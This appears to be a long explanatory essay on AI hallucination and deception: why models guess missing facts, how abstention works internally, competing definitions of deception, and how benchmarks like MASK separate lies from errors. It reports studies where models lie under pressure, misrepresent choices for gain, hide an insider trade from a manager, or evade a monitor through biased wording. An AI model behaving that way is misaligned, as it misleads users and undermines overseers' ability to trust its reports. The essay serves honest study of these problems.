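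Errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. In one part of the study, the model learned to work through tasks such as "Who died first, Darreus Hsiao or Aydn Cheung?" When the training examples for a task used unfamiliar facts, accuracy fell by an average of 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as who died later. It fell by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

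A fairly simple remedy is to add a small set of familiar facts at the end of fine-tuning. The researchers tried this on a model that they had otherwise fine-tuned only on unfamiliar facts. When familiar facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. Adding them at the end also helped with attributes that the familiar examples didn't cover, so it did more than remind the model of particular facts.

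The main experiments used a very small model and invented people, but the researchers found the same pattern with real facts, where accuracy on the affected kind of question fell by an average of 37%. They also repeated key experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Commercial chatbots may still behave differently.

These experiments are also only indirect evidence about abstention. The model had seen every fact in the invented-people test, and neither its training examples nor its test gave it a reason to say "I don't know". Dang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones, but the evidence that it also teaches a model to answer beyond its knowledge comes more from the earlier work by Kang and colleagues. Both effects are a problem for a company that hopes to fill gaps in a chatbot's knowledge by fine-tuning.

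### How a model recognises a familiar name

A model could avoid many guesses if it had an internal sign of whether it knew a subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such signs in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

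They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*, and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from a "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features appeared in the middle layers.

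To test whether these features affect what a model says, the researchers changed them artificially, which they call steering. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it declined slightly less often. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened.

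The researchers steered the model by adding a signal about twice as large as all its normal activity at that point, so the result alone doesn't show that the feature controls ordinary refusals. They got better evidence by altering the model so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature. It then declined to answer far less often, which suggests that it normally relies on that feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

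The features also help explain what fine-tuning does. Ferrando and colleagues found them with a tool trained on the base model, which nobody had taught to decline questions, yet the same features influenced refusals in the chat model. The model seems to learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and to connect that distinction to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information" during fine-tuning.

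This mechanism can go wrong because a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. Suppose a councillor shares her name with a famous singer, or appears in hundreds of news reports that never mention her birthday. The model will recognise her name, so it may give a birthday even though it has never seen the date. Ferrando and colleagues classified whole subjects as known or unknown, so their main features can't show whether a model knows a particular fact. They also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that help predict wrong answers.

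### Signals that come too late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model just before it replies, when it has a score for every possible first word. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

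Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference could be used to tell them apart correctly 81% of the time on average, so the models had information about which questions they should decline. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

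To find the parts of each model that influence this decision, Nguyen and colleagues then switched parts on and off by degrees. Typically, only about 5% mattered. Parts that pushed towards answering tended to come earlier in the model than parts that pushed towards abstaining. In the first 80% of the layers, the balance moved towards answering whether or not the model went on to abstain. When it correctly abstained, the later parts then pushed the balance sharply towards abstaining. When it wrongly answered, that push came later still and was too weak.

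When the researchers multiplied the signals that favour answering by ten, the models almost never declined a question they could have answered. But when they multiplied the signals that favour abstaining by as much as a thousand, the models still answered some of the unanswerable questions.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that favour answering, the models mostly became more likely to answer. The researchers explain that these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The picture of an early push and a late correction is therefore too simple.

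The researchers describe the errors as a failure of control, not knowledge. Their best evidence comes from a small classifier trained to read the relevant parts of each model. In 81.4% of cases it correctly decided whether to answer, which was 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own first-word scores. It also cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the models contained useful information that their replies didn't reflect. But the classifier was wrong in almost a fifth of cases, so this doesn't prove that a clear warning was present each time a model wrongly answered. Whether an answer given despite such a warning counts as deceptive depends on how deception is defined.

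The results are also only indirect evidence about missing training data. One set of questions had no definite answer, and the other two asked about passages that lacked the necessary information. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as when the councillor's birthday is. Ferrando and colleagues come closer to that case, but they studied older models and mainly tested whether the name was familiar.

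### Training a model to abstain

If scoring rules encourage guessing, changing the reward during training should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that added a reward for "I don't know" to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Training the model on examples of abstention first could also help, if done carefully.

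This supports the incentive account more directly than the four-model experiment does, because the reward changed how the models learned to respond. But the experiments included mathematics problems, which a model can get wrong through bad reasoning even if its training data is complete, so the results may not fully apply to questions about birthdays.

Whether a model scores better by guessing or abstaining depends on the reward for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model scores highest by never answering. If abstaining earns 0.1 points, it should guess even when it is only 11% sure. A developer who changes the reward is choosing how many right answers to give up to avoid wrong ones, and users of a medical chatbot may want a different balance from people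 doing a pub quiz.

Developers already train models to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's report on Gemma 2, which found that including examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data improved the model's factuality scores. But in large-scale tests cited by Nguyen and colleagues, even leading models failed to abstain reliably when a question was about an unknown future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Larger models and longer reasoning did not consistently solve the problem.

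Training a model to abstain doesn't supply the missing fact either. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for the councillor's birthday misleads fewer people, but it is no more useful to someone who needs the date.

### What web search can and can't fix

Web search can supply facts missing from the training data. A chatbot that looks up "PGGB" may find the Production Guild of Great Britain, and it can also look up who became minister after its training data ended. For facts that are rare in the training data but easy to find online, search is a more direct remedy than training the model to abstain.

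When a model can search, it has to judge whether the pages it finds state the answer, instead of whether it knows the answer itself. It still needs to abstain if they don't. A search for the councillor may return her election results, a speech and the birthday of someone with the same name. In two similar tests by Nguyen and colleagues, models received passages on the right subject that lacked the information they needed, and sometimes answered anyway. Those models were fairly small and weren't running live searches, so their error rates don't apply directly to a current chatbot.

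Some facts aren't available anywhere, so OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or how well it searches and reasons. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday that nobody has made public. A chatbot asked for that date should say it doesn't know, but on a test that counts only right answers, that reply scores slightly less on average than picking a date at random.

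## Can there be deception without intent?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a local councillor was born. The date appears nowhere in the training data, but the chatbot answers "3 May", and the user believes it. The councillor was born on 9 October, so the chatbot has given the user a false belief. Whether it has deceived her depends on what "deceive" means, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers define the word in different ways.

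### Misleading someone by accident

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. By that definition, the chatbot has deceived the user. However, a white object that looks red in a certain light would also deceive anyone who believes it is red, which is one reason the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls the definition too broad.

People can also cause false beliefs by accident. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In another, she mistakenly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells him so. A chatbot makes the same kind of mistake when it repeats a wrong birthday it learned from an unreliable website.

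Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi has deceived Paul. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan say that people can deceive unintentionally. Their 1977 definition covers anyone who causes another person to gain a false belief or lose a true one, or who allows this to happen. It would even apply to someone who accidentally distracts a forgetful friend and makes him forget something true. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and others hold that deceiving is always intentional. They use "mislead" as the wider term, which includes accidents.

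### Definitions that require an aim

According to the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, adds that the deceiver must do this by producing evidence. Writing a book that claims to prove vampires exist deceives a man who reads and believes it, but giving him a drug that makes him believe in vampires does not. A chatbot's reply would count as evidence, so whether the birthday case is deception depends on the chatbot's beliefs and aims.

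The belief condition is easier to meet than it looks. A model with no information about the councillor spreads its probability over every date, so if belief is a matter of probability, it is almost sure that she was not born on 3 May. If a belief is instead an answer that the model gives consistently, it has no belief about the date. But Carson's definition of deceiving, like Isenberg's of lying, requires only that the speaker doesn't believe the claim. In a supporting example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her.

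*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of intention from earlier work that researchers can apply to software, because it refers only to behaviour. In its example, a defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker can't see which. The attacker will attack only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender holds its position to look strong. To test whether it intends to prevent the attack, we imagine that the attacker was never going to attack. In that case, the weak defender would retreat. This shows that it held its position because of the effect on the attacker's decision, so it intended to influence that decision.

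Under this definition, one player deceives another about a claim if the first player intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the first player doesn't believe the claim. We can apply the same test to the chatbot by supposing that the user will write "3 May" in her calendar whatever it replies. A chatbot that gives the date because dates usually follow "was born on" would still give it. Her decision isn't the reason for its answer, so it has made a mistake but hasn't deceived her.

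*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites Ward and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who define intent through a system's behaviour or training. This approach makes it possible to test whether a model intends to deceive, because a model that gives an answer to achieve some outcome should behave differently when the outcome no longer depends on the answer. It leaves open whether models have intentions in the way that people do.

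### Definitions by effect

The survey *AI Deception* takes its functional definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver acts in a way that benefits the sender, or could benefit it.
- The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's own belief.

The user acts reasonably when she writes the date in her calendar, so the second condition holds. The third is harder to apply. If the chatbot had learned "3 May" from an unreliable website and gave it consistently, the user would now share its belief, and the condition would fail. If the chatbot was guessing, it has no belief to compare with hers. The survey says its definition avoids assumptions about a model's intentions, but the definition still requires the model to have beliefs.

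A calendar entry gives the chatbot no direct benefit, but it could still meet the benefit condition because the survey also counts benefits that are indirect, long-term or merely possible, such as continued use and good ratings. Almost any answer that a user accepts could benefit a chatbot in this sense, so the condition, taken literally, would exclude very little.

The survey avoids this result by treating hallucinations separately. If a model invents a reference because it lacks the real one, that is an error, even if the reference happens to impress the user. It becomes deception when the model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions. The survey lists three signs of this: the false statement becomes more likely when it brings a greater benefit, it recurs and grows stronger in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.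 The example of the councillor's birthday shows no such pattern, so it isn't deception even under this functional definition.

Training could change that verdict, depending on where the reward comes from. A test with known answers may reward guessing, but its grader can't be fooled into rewarding a wrong date. Human raters who can't check birthdays, however, may rate "3 May" highly because they believe it. If training then makes such answers more common, the model gives invented dates because people believed earlier ones. That would fit the survey's description of deception, even if neither the developers nor the raters wanted it. To show that this had happened, researchers would have to compare models trained with raters who could check the answers to models trained with raters who couldn't.

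Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use a functional definition that excludes the birthday case more directly. They adapt it from one the animal researcher Mitchell proposed in 1986. By this definition, a model's output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or the prompt, and if misleading a trusting recipient would help the model carry out its instructions. The councillor's birthday was never available, so stating a wrong date isn't deception.

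The case of a rare fact is less clear. If one local newspaper in the corpus printed the birthday, the date was available in the training data, but the model may not have learned it. The model could then meet the first part of the definition without being able to recall the right date. It would still not be deceptive, because giving the user the wrong date would not help it achieve any goal in its instructions.

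### Measuring only what the listener believes

A still broader approach ignores both what the model aims to do and whether it benefits. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called belief misalignment, the distance between what a listener believes after a conversation and the truth. In one of their scenarios, one model plays the seller of a house and another plays a buyer. If the house has no garage but the buyer goes from undecided to 95% sure that it has one, the buyer's belief has moved further from the truth.

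Abdulhai and colleagues found that this measure agreed with human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tested. They compared eight models and counted about 26% of the models' turns as deceptive, even when the instructions seemed harmless.

The councillor's birthday would count as well, because the user began without an opinion and is now confident of a false date. But the 26% doesn't measure how often models mislead people through ignorance, because the model playing the speaker in these conversations was given the facts. For example, the seller's instructions listed the true features of the house, so a false claim about the garage contradicted them. The measure would treat the two errors alike, although more training data would help only with the birthday.

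### Camouflage, reflexes and bluffs

Biologists have a similar problem with animals, which mislead each other in ways that may or may not involve anything like a plan. In 1986, Mitchell and Thompson introduced a framework of levels of deception, and Smith and colleagues apply a three-level version of it to AI.

Passive deception needs no action. A stick insect can't help looking like a twig, whether or not a predator is nearby. Smith and colleagues compare the insect to an image generator trained to produce pictures that another program can't tell from real ones.

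Conditioned deception is a response to something in the environment. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner thinks. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Researchers trained one model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Smith and colleagues place it at this level because it is probably just responding to the name.

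Tactical deception depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to think. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a good hand and to fold. If she thought he would see through the bluff, she would play differently.

The wrong birthday is a learned response to a question, so it is closer to conditioned deception than to tactical deception, but the match is imperfect. The stick insect's shape and the opossum's reflex survived because they fooled predators, and the dog kept whining because it worked. A base model produces dates because real text contains them in similar places. If nobody's mistaken belief helped shape that habit, the answer is more like the white object in coloured light than the stick insect.

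The levels can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on the loans. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that habit is the better explanation but say that only further investigation could confirm this.

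The definitions give the following verdicts on a model that guesses the councillor's birthday and has no internal sign that it is ignorant:

| Definition | Is it deception? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a false belief, on purpose or not | Yes | The user believes "3 May" |
| Belief misalignment | Yes | The user is further from the truth than before |
| Traditional definition | No | The model has no aim to mislead |
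| Carson's definition | No | The model has no aim to mislead |
| Definition from causal games | No | The user's decision doesn't explain the answer |
| Functional definition with a benefit to the sender | No | Any benefit is accidental |
| Functional definition with a truth available to the model | No | The model never had the date |
| Levels of deception | Conditioned at most | The answer doesn't depend on what the user thinks |

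### When the model has a sign that it doesn't know

The case is harder if the model has an internal signal that the councillor is unfamiliar but still gives the date with confidence. In Gemma 2, the features for unfamiliar names seem to provide such a signal. The user then falsely believes both that the councillor was born on 3 May and that the chatbot knows the date.

The internal sign could count as a belief. Smith and colleagues describe a view on which a system believes something if it has an internal representation of it. They prefer to say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps us predict its behaviour, though they accept that an internal representation may also be enough. But the sign shows that a name is unfamiliar rather than that the person's birthday is missing. And if the sign has no effect on the answer, it doesn't help us predict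 the answer either.

A doctor who hasn't seen an abnormal test result on the laboratory computer may tell the patient that everything looks fine. The patient has been let down, but the doctor hasn't lied. In a roughly similar way, information can be present in one part of a model without reaching the part that determines the reply.

Even if the signal is a belief, it doesn't give the model an aim. A guessing model already met Carson's belief condition without the signal, because it didn't believe its own answer. Michael deceives Gertrude because he sets out to convince her that the bridge is safe. Knowing that he has no idea about the bridge makes his behaviour worse, but he wouldn't be deceiving her if he were talking in his sleep. We therefore still need to know whether the chatbot gives the date in order to convince the user.

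The signal matters more under the functional definition in *AI Deception*, because with the signal, the user's belief that the chatbot knows the date clearly differs from what the model represents. The definition still requires the benefit to be systematic. Belief misalignment doesn't change, because the user believes the same things whether or not the model has the signal.

Chance can also produce a confident answer when "I don't know" is the more probable response. Chatbots usually pick each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model is asked for a date and gives "I don't know" a probability of 70%, with the remaining 30% divided among possible dates, about three users in ten will still get a date.

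In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models read a record and answered a question about it, such as whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. They usually favoured the true answer. In many cases, the rules for picking words excluded the false answer completely. In the remaining cases, about one answer in five was false. A false answer therefore doesn't prove that the model favoured it, let alone that it intended to deceive.

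### Is it bullshit?

A speaker may also not care whether what he says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts or his beliefs about them, and what he says may even be true. But he does try to deceive people about what he is up to. For example, a student who hasn't read a novel may fill an exam essay with plausible remarks about it. She doesn't care whether they are right, but she wants the examiner to think she is describing a book she has read.

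In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that "bullshit" describes a chatbot's false claims better than "lies" or "hallucinations". They say that programs like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that looks concerned with truth. They also think the choice of words matters because descriptions of a technology influence how policymakers and the public understand it.

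Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They discuss ways it might have the intentions needed for the hard kind, but in *Correction*, a note on the wording of their article, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) repeat that they aren't confident chatbots have any intentions at all.

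Soft bullshit fits the example of the councillor's birthday and doesn't require an aim. But Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to, so the soft kind leaves out something he considered essential. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. This objection is strong against calling chatbots hard bullshitters, but weaker against calling them soft ones, because Hicks and colleagues designed the soft version to avoid that problem.

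A bigger weakness is that the label "bullshit" applies equally to errors and correct answers. If a chatbot is indifferent to truth, it is just as indifferent when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly, so its indifference can't explain why it gets the councillor wrong and Einstein right. In the opinion piece *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge opposes blanket moral judgements and calls for memorable concepts that target particular kinds of faulty output. "Error from a missing fact" is less memorable than "bullshit", but it identifies what a developer should look for.

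Some evidence also counts against complete indifference to truth. GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, so its replies depended partly on whether it could answer correctly. Hicks and colleagues could respond that training a model to decline unfamiliar questions doesn't make it care about truth, just as a smoke alarm detects fires without caring about them. On that view, though, even a very reliable chatbot could produce nothing but bullshit.

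*AI Deception* distinguishes bullshit from deception by whether false beliefs reliably benefit the model. If an invented birthday happens to please one user, the benefit is a coincidence, so the answer is bullshit. If indifference to truth consistently made answers more engaging, and the resulting popularity affected which models a company kept, the pattern would count as deception.

### Banal deception and incidental falsehoods

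The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for everyday illusions that designers build into technology, such as a voice assistant's friendly human voice. Most users know they are talking to a machine, but they go along with the illusion because it makes the device easier to use.

Natale's idea explains part of the birthday case. A chatbot that writes in the first person and begins with "Of course!" can sound like someone remembering a fact. Designers chose or encouraged that style, even if they didn't want anyone to believe a wrong date. But users of voice assistants usually see through the illusion, while the user who was given the wrong birthday doesn't know that anything is wrong.

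Jones and Bergen use "banal" for a different problem, hallucinations, which can pollute sources of information without any strategy behind them. In their account, hallucinations mislead because users hold a chatbot to a higher standard of accuracy than it meets. The same "3 May" would do little harm to a user who knew the chatbot was guessing.

In their main definitions, Jones and Bergen use "deception" broadly and reserve "strategic deception" for systems that deceive selectively in response to rewards or instructions. They admit that this is broader than the ordinary meaning, which usually requires intent. They say non-strategic cases should arguably have a different name, such as "misleading output" or "incidental falsehoods".

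"Incidental falsehood" is a good name for the wrong birthday because it describes the error without suggesting a motive. It fits less well when the patient asks about side effects and hears about only two of the six, because those two are real. "Misleading output" covers both cases.

### What a broad or narrow definition is good for

A broad definition is useful for measuring harm. The user has the wrong date in her calendar whether the chatbot guessed, copied false information from a website or tried to fool her. Jones and Bergen also point out that researchers often can't tell why a model said something misleading. If the definition required a motive, they would have to guess it or leave such cases out.

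But a broad definition of deception doesn't help much in predicting what a model will do next. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a system that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the system reports that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it reports that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it reports that it will make the trade and hide it. Someone who saw only those reports might call the system deceptive, although the two tosses are independent. Offering the system a reward for secrecy wouldn't change how often it reports a cover-up.

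A narrow definition of deception concerns whether a model's false statements change when misleading someone would help it. Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models in simple games in which each player chooses A or B. The model chose first and then sent the other player a message about its choice. Misleading the other player could benefit the model in some games but not in others. In another version, the other player had already chosen, so the message could no longer affect the outcome. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and models were generally more likely to do so when it could help them. A model that was merely mistaken about a birthday, for example, would have no reason to behave like this, because its error shouldn't depend on whether the user's belief is useful to it.

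Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen play a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and would report to a manager called Amy, and varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen with negatively worded questions. The experiment suggests that the chance to mislead someone can influence a model's answer. It doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own, since the prompt supplied the role and the model could have learned the behaviour from its training data.

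The distinction also affects what developers should do. *AI Deception* recommends addressing hallucinations with better data and calibration, and deception with adversarial tests, causal analysis and governance measures. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because a model that understands its situation might actively undermine attempts to detect it. They accept that other misleading behaviour can also cause harm. Flattery, for example, can reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions, but developers can measure it and change the training to reduce it.

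When a chatbot wrongly gives a councillor's birthday as "3 May", the cause is easy to investigate. If the chatbot corrects the date after the user pastes in the councillor's official biography, the missing fact was probably the problem. If it recognises the right date when asked neutrally but goes back to "3 May" whenever someone would gain from the mistake, more data about the councillor won't help.

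## How can an evaluator tell a mistake from a lie?

Suppose a developer asks two chatbots the same 100 questions about a company's kettles, and each answers 70 correctly. The first chatbot's training data lacked the other 30 facts, so it guessed. The second can answer all 100 questions correctly, but it gave 30 false answers that make the kettles sound better. Their accuracy is the same, but more data about kettles would help only the first.

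To tell a mistake from a lie, an evaluator has to compare a chatbot's answers when it has a reason to mislead with its answers when it doesn't. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination as the probability of a wrong answer to a plain question, and lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the model knows the right one but has an incentive to say something false. If a model gets 5% of plain questions wrong, but 60% of the same questions wrong when false answers would help it sell kettles, ignorance can't explain most of the errors in the second case.

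### How MASK compares belief, statement and fact

The MASK benchmark makes this comparison on a large scale. It has 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and kept 500 private, so that they can notice if a model does well only on the published ones. Each example concerns a claim that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

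1. **Find the belief.** The evaluator asks about the poverty rate in neutral words and checks that the model's answers agree.
2. **Apply pressure.** A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false without telling it to lie. It might ask for a speech by a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared.
3. **Compare the statement with the belief.** If the model believes that the rate was above 5% but writes in the speech that it was below 5%, the evaluator records a lie.
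4. **Compare the belief with the fact.** If the model believes that the rate was below 5%, its belief is inaccurate.

Another language model reads the replies and records which answer, if any, each one clearly gives. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a clear answer. If the tested model avoids answering, Ren and colleagues don't record a lie.

MASK covers only false statements, so a chatbot that lists two of a medicine's six side effects would pass. The researchers also don't check in each case whether the model intended to mislead. They wrote the prompts so that a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, and they treat that as enough.

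### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The results for four of them show how differently honesty and accuracy can behave:

| Model | Lied | Clearly honest | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

(In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.)

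Grok 2 and GPT-4o had accurate beliefs about most of the claims but often contradicted them under pressure. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of the four. This doesn't make it especially honest, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases in which a model had no belief, larger models still tended to lie more, but the relationship was weaker. Ren and colleagues are therefore confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

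These percentages don't measure how often models lie in everyday use, because Ren and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had drawn a dishonest answer from an AI model. The automatic labels are also imperfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

The researchers also went back to GPT-4o after it had replied, tried to remove the pressure, and asked whether its answer had been true. GPT-4o's account matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. This is good evidence that the model could produce the right answer, but not that it intended to mislead anyone, since it could have been playing a role.

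Newer models have done much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces charts from an Anthropic report of April 2026, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic counts every reply that isn't a lie as honest, as Ren and colleagues do in their overall score, the equivalent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 73.4%. Part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the test, because most of the prompts are public.

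The result can affect whether a company releases a model. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a limit on MASK of a dishonesty rate below 50%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model mainly for programming. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still includes MASK, and xAI corrected the published result five days after the card appeared.

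### Wrong answers from a model that knows better

A model can also contradict what it knows when it has nothing to gain. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish errors caused by ignorance (HK−) from errors made despite knowledge (HK+). They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of general knowledge questions.

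Researchers tested what a model knew by having it answer each question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right, and attributed the error to ignorance if all six were wrong. They excluded facts the model got right only some of the time, so their method doesn't classify those.

They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Even with the mildest, an instruction to give factual and precise answers, the models got 4.0% to 11.9% of the known questions wrong. One model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal now answered "Arctic fox". When the prompt instead began with three wrong answers to other questions, the error rate rose to 10.6% to 23.5%.

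The wording may not explain all of these errors, because the original prompts included three correctly answered questions as examples and the prompt with the mild instruction included only one.

The two kinds of error also responded differently when the researchers added another instruction to be factual, whatever problems the text contained. In tests on 500 examples of each kind, this corrected between 9.0% and 51.0% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and the introduction, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. To avoid an error from ignorance, the model has to look up the missing fact or abstain.

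A model can know the right answer and still give a wrong one without meaning to. One of the introductions Simhi and colleagues use describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need to answer only two of four questions correctly to pass a test, and hints that Bob isn't very clever. A model that then answers wrongly may be confused by the text, or it may be writing the sort of answer Bob would give. The label Simhi and colleagues assign to such errors shows that the model was able to answer correctly, but not why it didn't.

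### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on how the evaluator asks. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a suggested cure was right.

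The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When they had seen too little of the training text, they could judge suggested answers at well above chance while almost never naming the right one themselves. One of the smaller models never closed this gap.

Large commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could usually both produce and recognise the answers for topics and years that people have written more about. When less had been written, they could often only recognise the answers, or do neither. The researchers didn't control what these models had read, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts.

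An evaluator who ignores the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it could mistake ignorance for a lie. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" when asked whether a councillor was born on 9 October, then writes "3 May" in a short profile of her. It seems to contradict its own belief, but it may have recognised the right date without being able to recall it. The evaluator should therefore also ask for the date in an open question that gives the chatbot no incentive to answer wrongly.

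Changing facts can also make a mistake look like a lie. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked about it. A chatbot might name the new minister and also agree that her predecessor is the minister. If an evaluator asks only about the predecessor, the chatbot will seem to firmly believe the old answer, and so to be lying when it names the new minister. Asking about both people would reveal the confusion.

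### One question, four outcomes

Suppose the Grand Hotel in a small town opened in 1926. (The hotel and the answers below are invented.) An evaluator asks a chatbot three times when the hotel opened, then puts the question in different words. Finally, she asks for a brochure and mentions that bookings rise when guests think the hotel is Victorian. The answers could look like this:

| Plain question, three times | Different words | Brochure | Most likely explanation |
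|---|---|---|---|
| 1887, 1887, 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | Mistaken belief |
| 1887, 1911, 1934 | 1902 | 1898 | Guess |
| 1926, 1926, 1926 | 1926 | 1887 | Possible lie |
| 1926, 1926, 1926 | 1887 | 1926 | Error despite knowledge |

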